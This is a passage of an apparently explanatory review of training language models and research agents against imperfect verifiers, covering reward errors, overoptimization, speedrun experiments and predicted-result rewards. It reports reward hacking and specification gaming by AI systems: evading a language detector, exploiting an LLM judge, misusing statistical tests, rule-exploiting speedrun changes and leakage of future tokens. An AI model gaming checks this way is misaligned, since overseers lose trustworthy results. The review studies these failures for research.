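| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
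| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The models learned to avoid wrong rejections. When the verifier rejected English, J started near 0 because hardly any correct answers passed. One model switched to Chinese, while the other got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. J then rose, and both models learned arithmetic.

Accepting wrong answers had the opposite effect. When the verifier accepted answers that were only roughly right, its false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, so learning stopped.

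Rewarding the words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because each word came with different habits. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began with the word and then mostly solved the problem correctly, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a "conditional advantage", the average advantage that outputs containing a phrase would get from a perfect verifier. Phrases that were common at the start of training led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded away and did no harm.

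A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted roughly right answers and removed one side of its tolerance, so that it accepted answers that were somewhat too high but none that were too low, or the reverse. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, yet the models ended up less accurate, especially the larger one. Yi and colleagues' theory suggests that this happens because the right answer is no longer at the centre of the accepted range.

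In these experiments, Egashira and colleagues used simple errors of their own choosing on one narrow task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the errors came from unit tests that accepted some wrong programs in a widely used set of programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the model's training reward by 8.4 points but its accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. Wrong acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy did not fall, so the model apparently found no general way to exploit the errors.

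Language models acting as verifiers have done worse. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Another experiment found a rough threshold, where training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse and training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures can't be used as a safety margin for judges in general, because a model can learn to exploit one judge more easily than another with the same accuracy.

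A fixed verifier's error rates can also change. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier working without an answer key accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's. The strong model's mistakes were presumably harder to spot, as they were for the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. If the same happens during training, J falls as the model improves, even if the model never learns to trick the verifier.

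### Overoptimization

Many verifiers give a score instead of a pass or a fail, and J does not apply to them directly. Training against an imperfect score can lead to a related problem called overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict which of two answers the gold model would score higher. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

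One way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The more answers there are to choose from, the further the chosen ones move from the model's usual output. Gao and colleagues measured this distance by d, the square root of a standard quantity called the KL divergence, and found that the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − βd)

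The constant α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β is the rate at which the proxy becomes misleading. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is lost. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, quality rose and fell in a similar way, but with β × log d in place of βd in the formula. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before quality fell.

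Random error in the score can't easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting high scores then partly selects for favorable noise, so true quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. If quality and noise vary equally, it rises half as fast. A decline requires an error that grows as the model produces unfamiliar kinds of answers. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and training can then push the length well past the point where it helps. Systematic errors can therefore reverse progress, while random errors waste effort, as they do with pass-or-fail verifiers.

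Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far optimization can safely go with a given amount of data. If K is the KL divergence (the square of d) and M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, the achievable gain in real quality grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

Optimizing beyond K ≈ log M brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization. Because this limit grows logarithmically, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles the safe K and raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

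The derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing some answers gives no information about the rest. Real reward models do generalize from one answer to another, but the formula still fitted them well. Both sets of experiments also use a gold model in place of people, so they don't measure any gap between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that can. A loop that trains on predicted experiment results faces the same risk, because a prediction is also an imperfect score.

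### How often does a trusted check have to step in?

One remedy for a verifier with systematic errors is to use a better one some of the time. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating their faulty verifiers with a perfect one. When the faulty verifier alone had caused a plateau, using the perfect one at every tenth step restored most of the lost progress. When it had caused a collapse, the same schedule only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier at every second step.

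Even then, the models usually kept using the rewarded phrase, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both verifiers. The faulty verifier then approved every output and provided no training signal, so all the useful learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier. At that point, using the faulty verifier no longer reduces the number of checks needed from the perfect one, which takes more resources to run.

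## Can experiment results serve as the verifier for machine learning research?

In machine learning research, the closest thing to a trusted check is to try an idea and measure the result. For example, someone who thinks a new optimizer will speed up training can implement it, train a model with it and check whether training is faster. Faking a measured result is harder than impressing a judge. But the result also depends on the quality of the code, chance, and the size of the model tested.

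*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically runs hundreds of such tests at a time. One language model, the proposer, suggests ideas in ordinary English. The rest of the system, the executor, tests each idea and gives it a score.

### From an idea to a score

The executor works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the idea and the existing training code and writes ten versions of the necessary change. If a version can't be merged into the code, the model sees the error and can revise it up to twice. The executor keeps the first version that merges.
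2. A scheduler waits for free GPUs and assigns the experiment to them.
3. A worker machine runs the modified program and returns the score, or reports a failure if the program crashes.

Si and colleagues used it on two problems. One comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Si and colleagues gave each idea the same 25 minutes of training and scored it by 1 ÷ loss.

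The other problem is to improve the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics. The score is the model's highest accuracy on a set of validation problems within a fixed training time.

The search for better ideas ran for about ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round for nanoGPT and 50 for GRPO. After the first round, the proposer spent half its ideas on variants of those that had beaten the baseline. For the other half, it saw a random sample of earlier ideas and had to suggest something different. The share of variants grew over time. The proposer learned only from the results in its prompt, since the search never changed its parameters. (Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the same scores, which raised the average idea but not the best one.)

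| Problem | Baseline | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| nanoGPT: minutes to reach a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human result for GRPO comes from students in a Stanford course who had the same assignment. The human result for nanoGPT is the speedrun record as of December 2025, which many people had contributed to over a year and a half.

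The experiment results helped the proposer. With GPT-5 on nanoGPT, three rounds of search did much better than 240 ideas suggested without feedback. But GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon stopped improving, and only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas.

The gain over the GRPO baseline is far too big to be luck, but the lead over the best student could be. The accuracies that Si and colleagues list for single ideas are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a validation set of 500 problems. In that case the search beat the student by three problems, while chance in which problems were chosen would move a score of 69% by about two points, or ten problems. The winning score is also probably inflated, because it is the peak of a training run and the best of about 500 ideas.

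### Good ideas and bad code

An idea can fail because the model implementing it, the executor, doesn't write working code. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own GRPO ideas, 84% of them ran and produced a score, but when GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas, only 42% did. On nanoGPT, the figures were 90% and 78%. Success therefore depends heavily on the executor, and a model trained on these results to propose ideas would partly learn which ideas its executor can implement.

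These failures are also systematic. Si and colleagues found that most came from ideas that needed complicated changes or extra software, so ambitious ideas are more likely to get no score. A model trained on the results would gradually stop suggesting such ideas, as happens with any verifier that always rejects one kind of good output.

Code can run and still test the wrong thing. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 461 experiments from published papers to carry out. In the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.2% of the implementations ran, but only 14.9% both ran and did what the experiment required. More than half of the implementations that ran would therefore have produced results about something other than the intended idea. Agents have become much better at programming since then, but this kind of error is still harder to detect than a crash.

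One of Sonnet's ideas for GRPO shows how hard it can be to tell a bad idea from bad code. Sonnet proposed a small bonus for answers that differ from the others in their group, which closely resembles a method from a recent research paper. The model trained this way scored 19.2%, compared with a baseline of 48.0%. According to the description of the code, even wrong answers could earn the bonus, so in a group with no correct answers, the training rewarded only being different. A version that gave the bonus only to correct answers might have done much better, but the search recorded a single low score for the idea.

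People make the same kind of mistake. In a history of the speedrun, METR (2026), an AI agent evaluation nonprofit, describes a setting that the compiled code ignored for months. Any experiment that changed only this setting would have shown no effect. An AI system called Station eventually found the bug.

Even correct code can give a misleading result if nobody adjusts the other settings. A new optimizer often needs a different learning rate, so testing it at the old one puts it at a disadvantage. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that dropped promising optimizers for this reason. It gives SOAP as a possible example, and a form of SOAP later appeared in both agents' best recipes. A fair test requires running each idea at several settings, and trying five learning rates instead of one takes five times as many experiments.

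### Lucky winners

Two training runs with the same code usually end with slightly different losses because the program sets the model's initial parameters, and often the order of the data, at random. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and some seeds happen to give better results.

The speedrun's rules in *modded nanogpt* account for this. A new record needs enough runs to show that the average loss is at most 3.28, at a significance level of p < 0.01. Contestants also can't change the training or validation text.

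Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* used a stricter test for a branch of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. A recipe had to run on eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859, which a recipe with a true average of 3.28 would manage about once in 1,000 tries. That margin implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs. A baseline that the contest had accepted at 3,250 steps needed 3,290 to pass the stricter test.

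Si and colleagues' search lowered the loss after 25 minutes from 3.255 to 3.141. If seeds matter about as much in their version, that improvement is almost 90 times the standard deviation of 0.0013. But most research deals with much smaller gains, where a search will find lucky results as well as good ideas.

Suppose a proposer suggests 128 changes that have no effect. If each is run once and the noise is normally distributed, the best is expected to look about 2.6 standard deviations better than average. In the speedrun, that is a loss about 0.0034 lower, which would pass a 1% test on a single run. The test limits the risk of a false positive for each change separately, so the chance that at least one of the 128 passes is 72%. With a 0.1% test, it is 12%.

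The remedy is to run the promising ideas again. Suppose 3 of the 128 ideas are real improvements of two standard deviations each and the other 125 have no effect. The table compares three ways of testing them, assuming the baseline's average is known. With one run, an idea has to beat the baseline by two standard deviations to pass. With eight runs, the average is much more precise, so one standard deviation is enough.

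| Procedure | Total runs | Real improvements accepted, on average | Useless changes accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | 128 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Eight runs each | 1,024 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| One run each, then eight new runs for the best 16 | 256 | 2.3 | 0.03 |

When each idea is tested with a single run, about two thirds of the accepted ideas are useless, and a self-training loop would train on them as successes. Testing in two stages, with new runs for the ideas that pass the first, removes nearly all of the useless ideas using a quarter of the compute needed to run everything eight times, though it misses about one real improvement in four. The second stage should count only the new runs, because the ideas were selected for their first results, which luck tends to inflate.

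Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it equally reliably. As a field uses up its large improvements, verifying new ones by experiment therefore takes more runs. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reported a speedrun record of 81.2 seconds, a gain of 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%, after dozens of failed experiments. Some contests exclude tiny gains. The *record submissions* page for OpenAI's Parameter Golf, another contest for small language models, requires an improvement of at least 0.005 in loss and statistical evidence from several runs.

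Researchers can save some of this compute by comparing two recipes on the same seed. In Prime Intellect's experiments, changing the seed affected the loss much more than repeating a recipe on the same seed, which still changed the loss slightly because GPUs don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. In 42 of about 100 runs, AI agents discovered this difference without being told, and several redesigned their tests around it. The method probably works best for small changes, since a seed that helps one recipe may not help a very different one.

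In another speedrun experiment, METR (2026) showed how much repeat runs can change results. It gave AI agents up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026 and told them to confirm promising results with eight runs. All the agents measured an improvement. METR then ran every claimed improvement at least 40 more times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Opus 4.8 kept about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

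### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

Repeat runs help only with random errors. During development, Si and colleagues several times found that a proposed change to the attention mechanism let the model see later words in the text it was meant to predict. This lowers the loss dramatically on every seed without teaching the model anything. They responded by locking all the evaluation settings and writing a test that makes the model predict one word at a time, with the later words unavailable. For GRPO, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the executor couldn't change.

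These precautions take little computing, but somebody has to think of each loophole. Prime Intellect added several of its rules after agents in earlier experiments misused the statistical test, for example by choosing how many runs to count. A similar problem came up in a contest to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable cut the record from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds with a real improvement, but that people had to regrade its work at length to separate this improvement from changes that only exploited the rules.

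### Using the same validation set again and again

A search also uses the same validation set for hundreds of decisions, so it can select models that happen to suit those examples. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied this on MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past Kaggle data science competitions. Each agent wrote and revised programs for 24 hours, guided by validation scores, and submitted the program that scored best. For AIDE, a leading agent, validation scores kept rising, but performance on the hidden test data levelled off and then fell slightly.

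Toledo and colleagues then chose each agent's final program by its test score instead, which nobody can do in a real competition. The share of attempts that earned a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, so the agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. The researchers recovered much of this gain by submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting whichever did best on the test. Both gains somewhat overstate how much the agents lost through their original choice of program, because picking the best of several test scores also rewards luck.

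The damage could come from overfitting, in which the search adapts to the validation examples, or from unreliable scores. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two causes. In the earlier experiments, agents scored their own programs and could split the data differently each time. A program could win because its split was easy, or because a bug gave it a perfect score regardless of the data.

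Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labelled data once. Agents trained on 80%, a separate program used 10% to score their work during the search, and the last 10% was used only to choose the final submission. The agents never saw the answers for either 10%. The table shows the average percentile the agents would have reached on the Kaggle leaderboards.

| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
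|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own programs | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With fixed scoring, the agents kept improving for three days. Making the final choice with the 10% of examples that had guided the search also worked about as well as making it with the 10% that hadn't. If the search had adapted to its validation examples, the unused ones should have worked much better. So most of the earlier decline probably came from unreliable scoring, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may appear when agents use more compute.

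Statistical theory explains why reuse can be dangerous, and also why it often isn't. Suppose someone fixes N models in advance and tests them on n validation examples. With 95% probability, no model's true error rate exceeds its measured one by more than

√(ln(20N) ÷ 2n)

With 10,000 examples, the limit is 1.2 percentage points for one model and only 2.1 points for 500 models. But a research agent sees each score before it writes the next program. Even if it learned only "better" or "worse" from each score, 500 scores could lead it to any of 2^500 different programs, which raises the limit to 13 points.

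That is a worst case, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses compression to explain why ordinary machine learning research usually stays far from it. The number of short descriptions is limited, so a winning recipe that can be specified in a few words can't contain much information about the quirks of the validation set. For example, a higher learning rate is less likely to overfit the validation set than a long list of finely tuned constants.

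Fresh data is the most direct remedy, but the model can't train on examples set aside for testing. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave up a fifth of their training data. Ordinary text is plentiful, so a new validation set for a language model is very easy to make, but new competition problems with reliable answers are scarce. A fresh set also loses its value once researchers start using it to make decisions.

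### From a small model to a large one

These checks can all confirm that an idea works in the experiment, but researchers usually want to know whether it will work in a much larger model, which Si and colleagues did not test. Their best GRPO recipe drops two of the algorithm's safeguards, which limit how much an update can change the model. Training might stay stable without them in a short run on a small model but not in a longer run.

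Some small-scale discoveries carry over to large models. The optimizer Muon was invented for the speedrun, and METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it. But Muon, the third speedrun record, is one of 77 that METR counts up to March 2026, and METR classifies most of them as simpler or more specialised changes. It expects many tricks that depend on the small scale not to transfer.

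Testing at a larger scale takes far more computing than any other form of confirmation. A model with ten times as many parameters usually trains on about ten times as much text, so training it takes roughly 100 times as much computing. One of Si and colleagues' nanoGPT experiments uses 8 GPUs for 25 minutes, or about 3.3 GPU-hours. The same experiment would take about 330 GPU-hours with ten times the parameters and text, and about 33,000 with 100 times as much of both. The whole search of 800 ideas took at most about 2,700 GPU-hours.

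Researchers can therefore run large-scale tests on only a few of the most promising ideas. To choose them, they often test each idea on a series of increasingly large models and check whether its advantage shrinks or grows. This takes less compute than a full-size test, but an idea that helps only large models will do badly in the first round and be dropped. These may be the most valuable ideas, since METR cites research which found that the biggest gains in efficiency have come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

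### What newer models have achieved

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found in 2025 that models struggled to reproduce speedrun improvements people had already made, even with detailed hints. In May 2026, Prime Intellect let Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 work on the branch of the contest that counts training steps. Over about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, Opus reduced the count to 2,930 and GPT-5.5 reduced it to 2,950, both below the human record of 2,990.

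Both agents could read other contestants' public work and relied on it heavily. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Researchers also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules.

For its August experiments, Prime Intellect cut off internet access and ran 18 models on their own for up to almost nine days. The models started from 3,290 steps, and the latest human record claim was 2,600. These are some of the best confirmed results, from the company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

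| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The running times differ, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time or equal numbers of experiments. Small differences further down the table mean little, because two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours.

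Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The stronger models were better at interpreting noisy results. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky seed, or mistook their own bug for a flaw in the idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique that way. Stronger models tried borderline ideas on three seeds and ran eight only when the result looked promising. They also went back to rejected ideas after changing the recipe, and Opus 5 set one of its records with a setting it had previously dismissed. Fable 5 made progress late in its run by testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

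A training loop that stores one score per idea would keep those early rejections permanently. The value of a change depends on the rest of the recipe, so even an accurate score can go out of date, whereas a Lean proof stays valid regardless of later results.

The gains on the main speedrun, which is timed in seconds, have been more modest. METR asked the contest's maintainer to review the improvements that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made. The maintainer would accept about 70% of the changes, but these accounted for only about 60% of the speedup from Opus and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. The rejected changes included one that stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target, and one that froze part of the model just before that point. Both made the program faster, but the maintainer considered them too closely fitted to this target to be worth keeping.

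## Can predicted results replace most of the experiments?

Reinforcement learning needs far more test results than a laboratory can afford to get from experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of training a proposer this way. A modest training run might have 100 updates, with 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation, or 25,600 proposals. Testing one proposal can require training a language model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens, which takes about 45 hours on a B200, one of Nvidia's AI chips. At that rate, testing all of them would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

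A verifier would need less compute if it predicted each experiment's result instead of measuring it. Researchers call a model that does this a research world model. It estimates the result from a description of the proposed change. It can replace experiments only if its predictions are accurate and stay accurate while another model trains on them.

### Which of two ideas works better?

The simplest test is to pick the better of two ideas. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of competing methods from conference papers and counted a method as better if it won on more of the paper's benchmarks. At least one method in each pair came out after June 2024, too late for the models to have read about it in training. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times. A model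 that guessed at random each time would average 25%, or 50% if it kept the same guess for both orders.

GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a program that looked up related papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77%. On 45 pairs about language processing, it got 64.4% right, while a majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. But papers mostly report methods that worked, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs, each with an unpublished idea and its baseline. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

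In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on pairs from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 under the same rule about both orders. All the training pairs came from language processing, but the training also helped in other fields, where the small model's score rose from 3.6% to 45.7%. That was about the same as GPT-5, whose accuracy also fell in those fields. Part of the gain from training probably came from learning to give the same answer in both orders.

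Wen and colleagues also tried a self-training step like the one in *STaR*. They had GPT-4.1 explain its predictions, then trained it on the explanations that had led to correct predictions. Accuracy fell slightly, to 48%. Because there are only two possible answers, a worthless explanation passes this filter half the time by chance.

### How large is the gain?

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) showed five leading models 288 changes to programs for eight old data science competitions and asked them to predict the new score after each change. Three of the five models had proposed the changes, half of them meant to improve the score and half to make it worse. These three showed no sign of being more optimistic about their own ideas.

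The main measure was R², the share of the variation that predictions and results have in common, which is 0 for random guesses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 0.49. Under a simple statistical model, the idea it ranked highest out of many would give about 70% of the gain from the best one (the square root of 0.49). It also predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of ideas, compared with 50% for random guessing.

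All five models underestimated large changes. Some predictions were in the wrong direction. For example, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large parameters to make a dog breed classifier worse. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. The deliberately harmful ideas probably make this test easier than real research, where researchers expect every proposal to help and the differences are smaller. But each experiment ran only once, so some of the apparent errors are due to chance.

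*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimated how much of the error could be due to chance. The benchmark measures skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a fixed coding agent runs them, with a limit of 40 hours on one H100 chip. On average across tasks, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

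Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately on 1,173 experiments from these runs. Models had to predict each experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. They then divided each prediction error by the typical change between consecutive scores.

| Prediction | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
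| Halfway from the last-score error to the noise limit, about where the best models are | 0.41 |
| Perfect prediction, given the noise between repeat runs | at least 0.211 |

If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap between the last-score error and the noise limit by October 2030. This forecast is weak because it extends a curve through a handful of models four years ahead. The strongest models were also worse than experts at allowing for noise. The best human researchers measured the spread between repeat runs at the start and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that spread, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

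### Records of past experiments

A model predicts results much better when it can read about similar experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experimental records from nine research settings, which took 171,862 GPU-hours to produce. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and real gains, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. With records from the same setting in its prompt, Claude Opus 5's average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77. On a different group of tests, it rose from 0.63 to 0.73 with records only from other settings.

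Records from other settings also helped the model choose better experiments. In five settings, the task was to pick 3 of 16 candidates, and the score was the gap between the best of the three and the best of the 16. Wang and colleagues measured this gap in bits per byte, the average number of bits a language model needs to encode each byte of text. The gap was 0.0111 for random picks, 0.0025 for the model without records, and 0.0012 for the model with records from other settings.

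Records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with records (correlation 0.64) ranked ideas better than the strongest without them (0.62). Increasing Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level raised it to 0.89.

Records from one setting can mislead in another. Variants of the optimizer Muon had mostly helped elsewhere. A statistical method that looks for similar past experiments therefore predicted that one variant would improve NanoChat, a recipe for training small language models, by 0.018 bits per byte. But NanoChat's standard recipe already uses Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5, which could read the recipe but had no records of past experiments, predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

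### Choosing which experiments to run

Predictions are safest when used to choose the next experiment, because running it exposes any overestimate. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added a predictor to a research agent. The agent's average score on a set of machine learning tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments. Both versions needed about 15 hours to reach the score the original agent reached in 24. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a predictor trained on records of executed programs, which beat much larger general-purpose models at a far lower cost per prediction.

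Researchers can also stop an experiment early if it looks unpromising. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On their scale, 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast. The best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves, barely ahead of a curve-fitting program at 0.62. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method reliably recognised runs that would fail.

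Even perfect forecasts of this kind would not solve the cost problem. Running the first fifth of each of 25,600 experiments would still cost over $3 million, so most proposals would have to get their rewards without any experiment.

### Predicted results as rewards

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained research agents in this way. They split each prediction into three parts:

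predicted score = real score + bias + noise

Noise averages out over many predictions, and smaller updates reduce its effect, but bias does not average out. Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the trained model can end up from the best possible one. Bias adds a term proportional to B² to this limit, where B is the largest bias. Neither more training steps nor smaller updates reduce this term, though the actual damage may be smaller than the limit allows.

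Their remedy is to run real experiments for about 10% of the groups of proposals. The training program uses these results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into more realistic ones. It also gives the real results more weight when the predictions are poor. Training ran three to four times as fast as with real experiments alone, and the agents did as well or better.

But the conversion curve never reverses the order of two predictions, so it can correct a predictor that overrates every idea it scores highly, but not one that ranks a bad idea above a good one.

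### How LM2LM works

Lin and colleagues try to correct the ranking as well. Their method, LM2LM, trains a proposer to suggest changes to the architecture or training recipe of small language models. The gain from a proposal is the validation loss of the standard recipe minus the loss after the change.

1. Run 100 experiments with known techniques, spread over 40 training tasks, and record the gains.
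2. Show the proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, a task and up to eight earlier results. It writes eight proposals.
3. Have GPT-6 Sol, the research world model, read the records and predict the gain from each proposal. Its parameters never change.
4. Turn the predictions into rewards and update the proposer.
5. After steps 16, 40 and 64, run about 30 to 40 of the proposals with the highest predictions, once each. Add the results to the records that GPT-6 Sol reads.

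The reward in step 4 starts as the predicted gain divided by a scale for the task, which is the random variation between repeat runs or the typical spread of the predictions, whichever is larger. On a task with a scale of 0.002, a predicted gain of 0.004 becomes a reward of 2. The program limits rewards to between −6 and 6 so that a few extreme predictions can't dominate training. It then makes three adjustments:

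- A proposal gains a little if its general approach is rare among the eight and loses a little if the approach is common.
- A proposal that repeats an earlier experiment scores one point below the worst valid proposal. Otherwise, the proposer could earn high rewards by copying a success from its prompt.
- A proposal that the coding agent can't implement gets −6.

The update compares each reward with the group's average, as in GRPO. LM2LM also uses predictions in place of experiments when it builds new training situations. Because 100 records don't provide much variety, the "earlier results" that the proposer reads soon include predicted ones.

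By step 96, GPT-6 Sol had scored about 24,600 proposals, while the project had run 200 experiments. The predictions cost about 3.5 cents each, or less than $900 in total, while a real experiment cost nearly $200 on average.

### What LM2LM gained

Lin and colleagues tested the proposers on ten new tasks, whose model sizes or training budgets differed from those of the training tasks. Each proposer wrote four proposals for each of 78 research situations, and a coding agent ran all of them. Sixty situations involved the usual autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time. The other 18 involved diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill in the gaps.

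| Proposer | Autoregressive: average gain | Autoregressive: harmful proposals | Diffusion: average gain | Diffusion: harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| The same, with 300 records in its prompt | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
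| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on all 300 experiments | −12.19 | 71.5% | −3.09 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on the successful ones | −22.95 | 66.5% | −3.72 | 52.8% |
| LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

The autoregressive gains are thousandths of a bit per byte, and the diffusion gains are hundredths of a nat per token, a different unit of loss. LM2LM's average autoregressive gain was a reduction in loss of about 1.3%.

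LM2LM has the highest average on both autoregressive and diffusion models, but its autoregressive lead is uneven. Four fifths of the total gain comes from the Qwen3 family, which accounts for 12 of the 60 situations. Without Qwen3, LM2LM averages 4.42 and the best baseline 3.09. In head-to-head comparisons, LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in only 51.7% of autoregressive situations and lost all 17 that involved NanoChat. On diffusion models, LM2LM won 72.2% of the comparisons.

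In another test, Lin and colleagues excluded every Qwen3 experiment from both training and the records. LM2LM averaged 53.72 on Qwen3, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records. This is good evidence that the proposer learned something general, though the Qwen3 experiments use the same training text and evaluation as the OLMo-3 experiments, which stayed in training.

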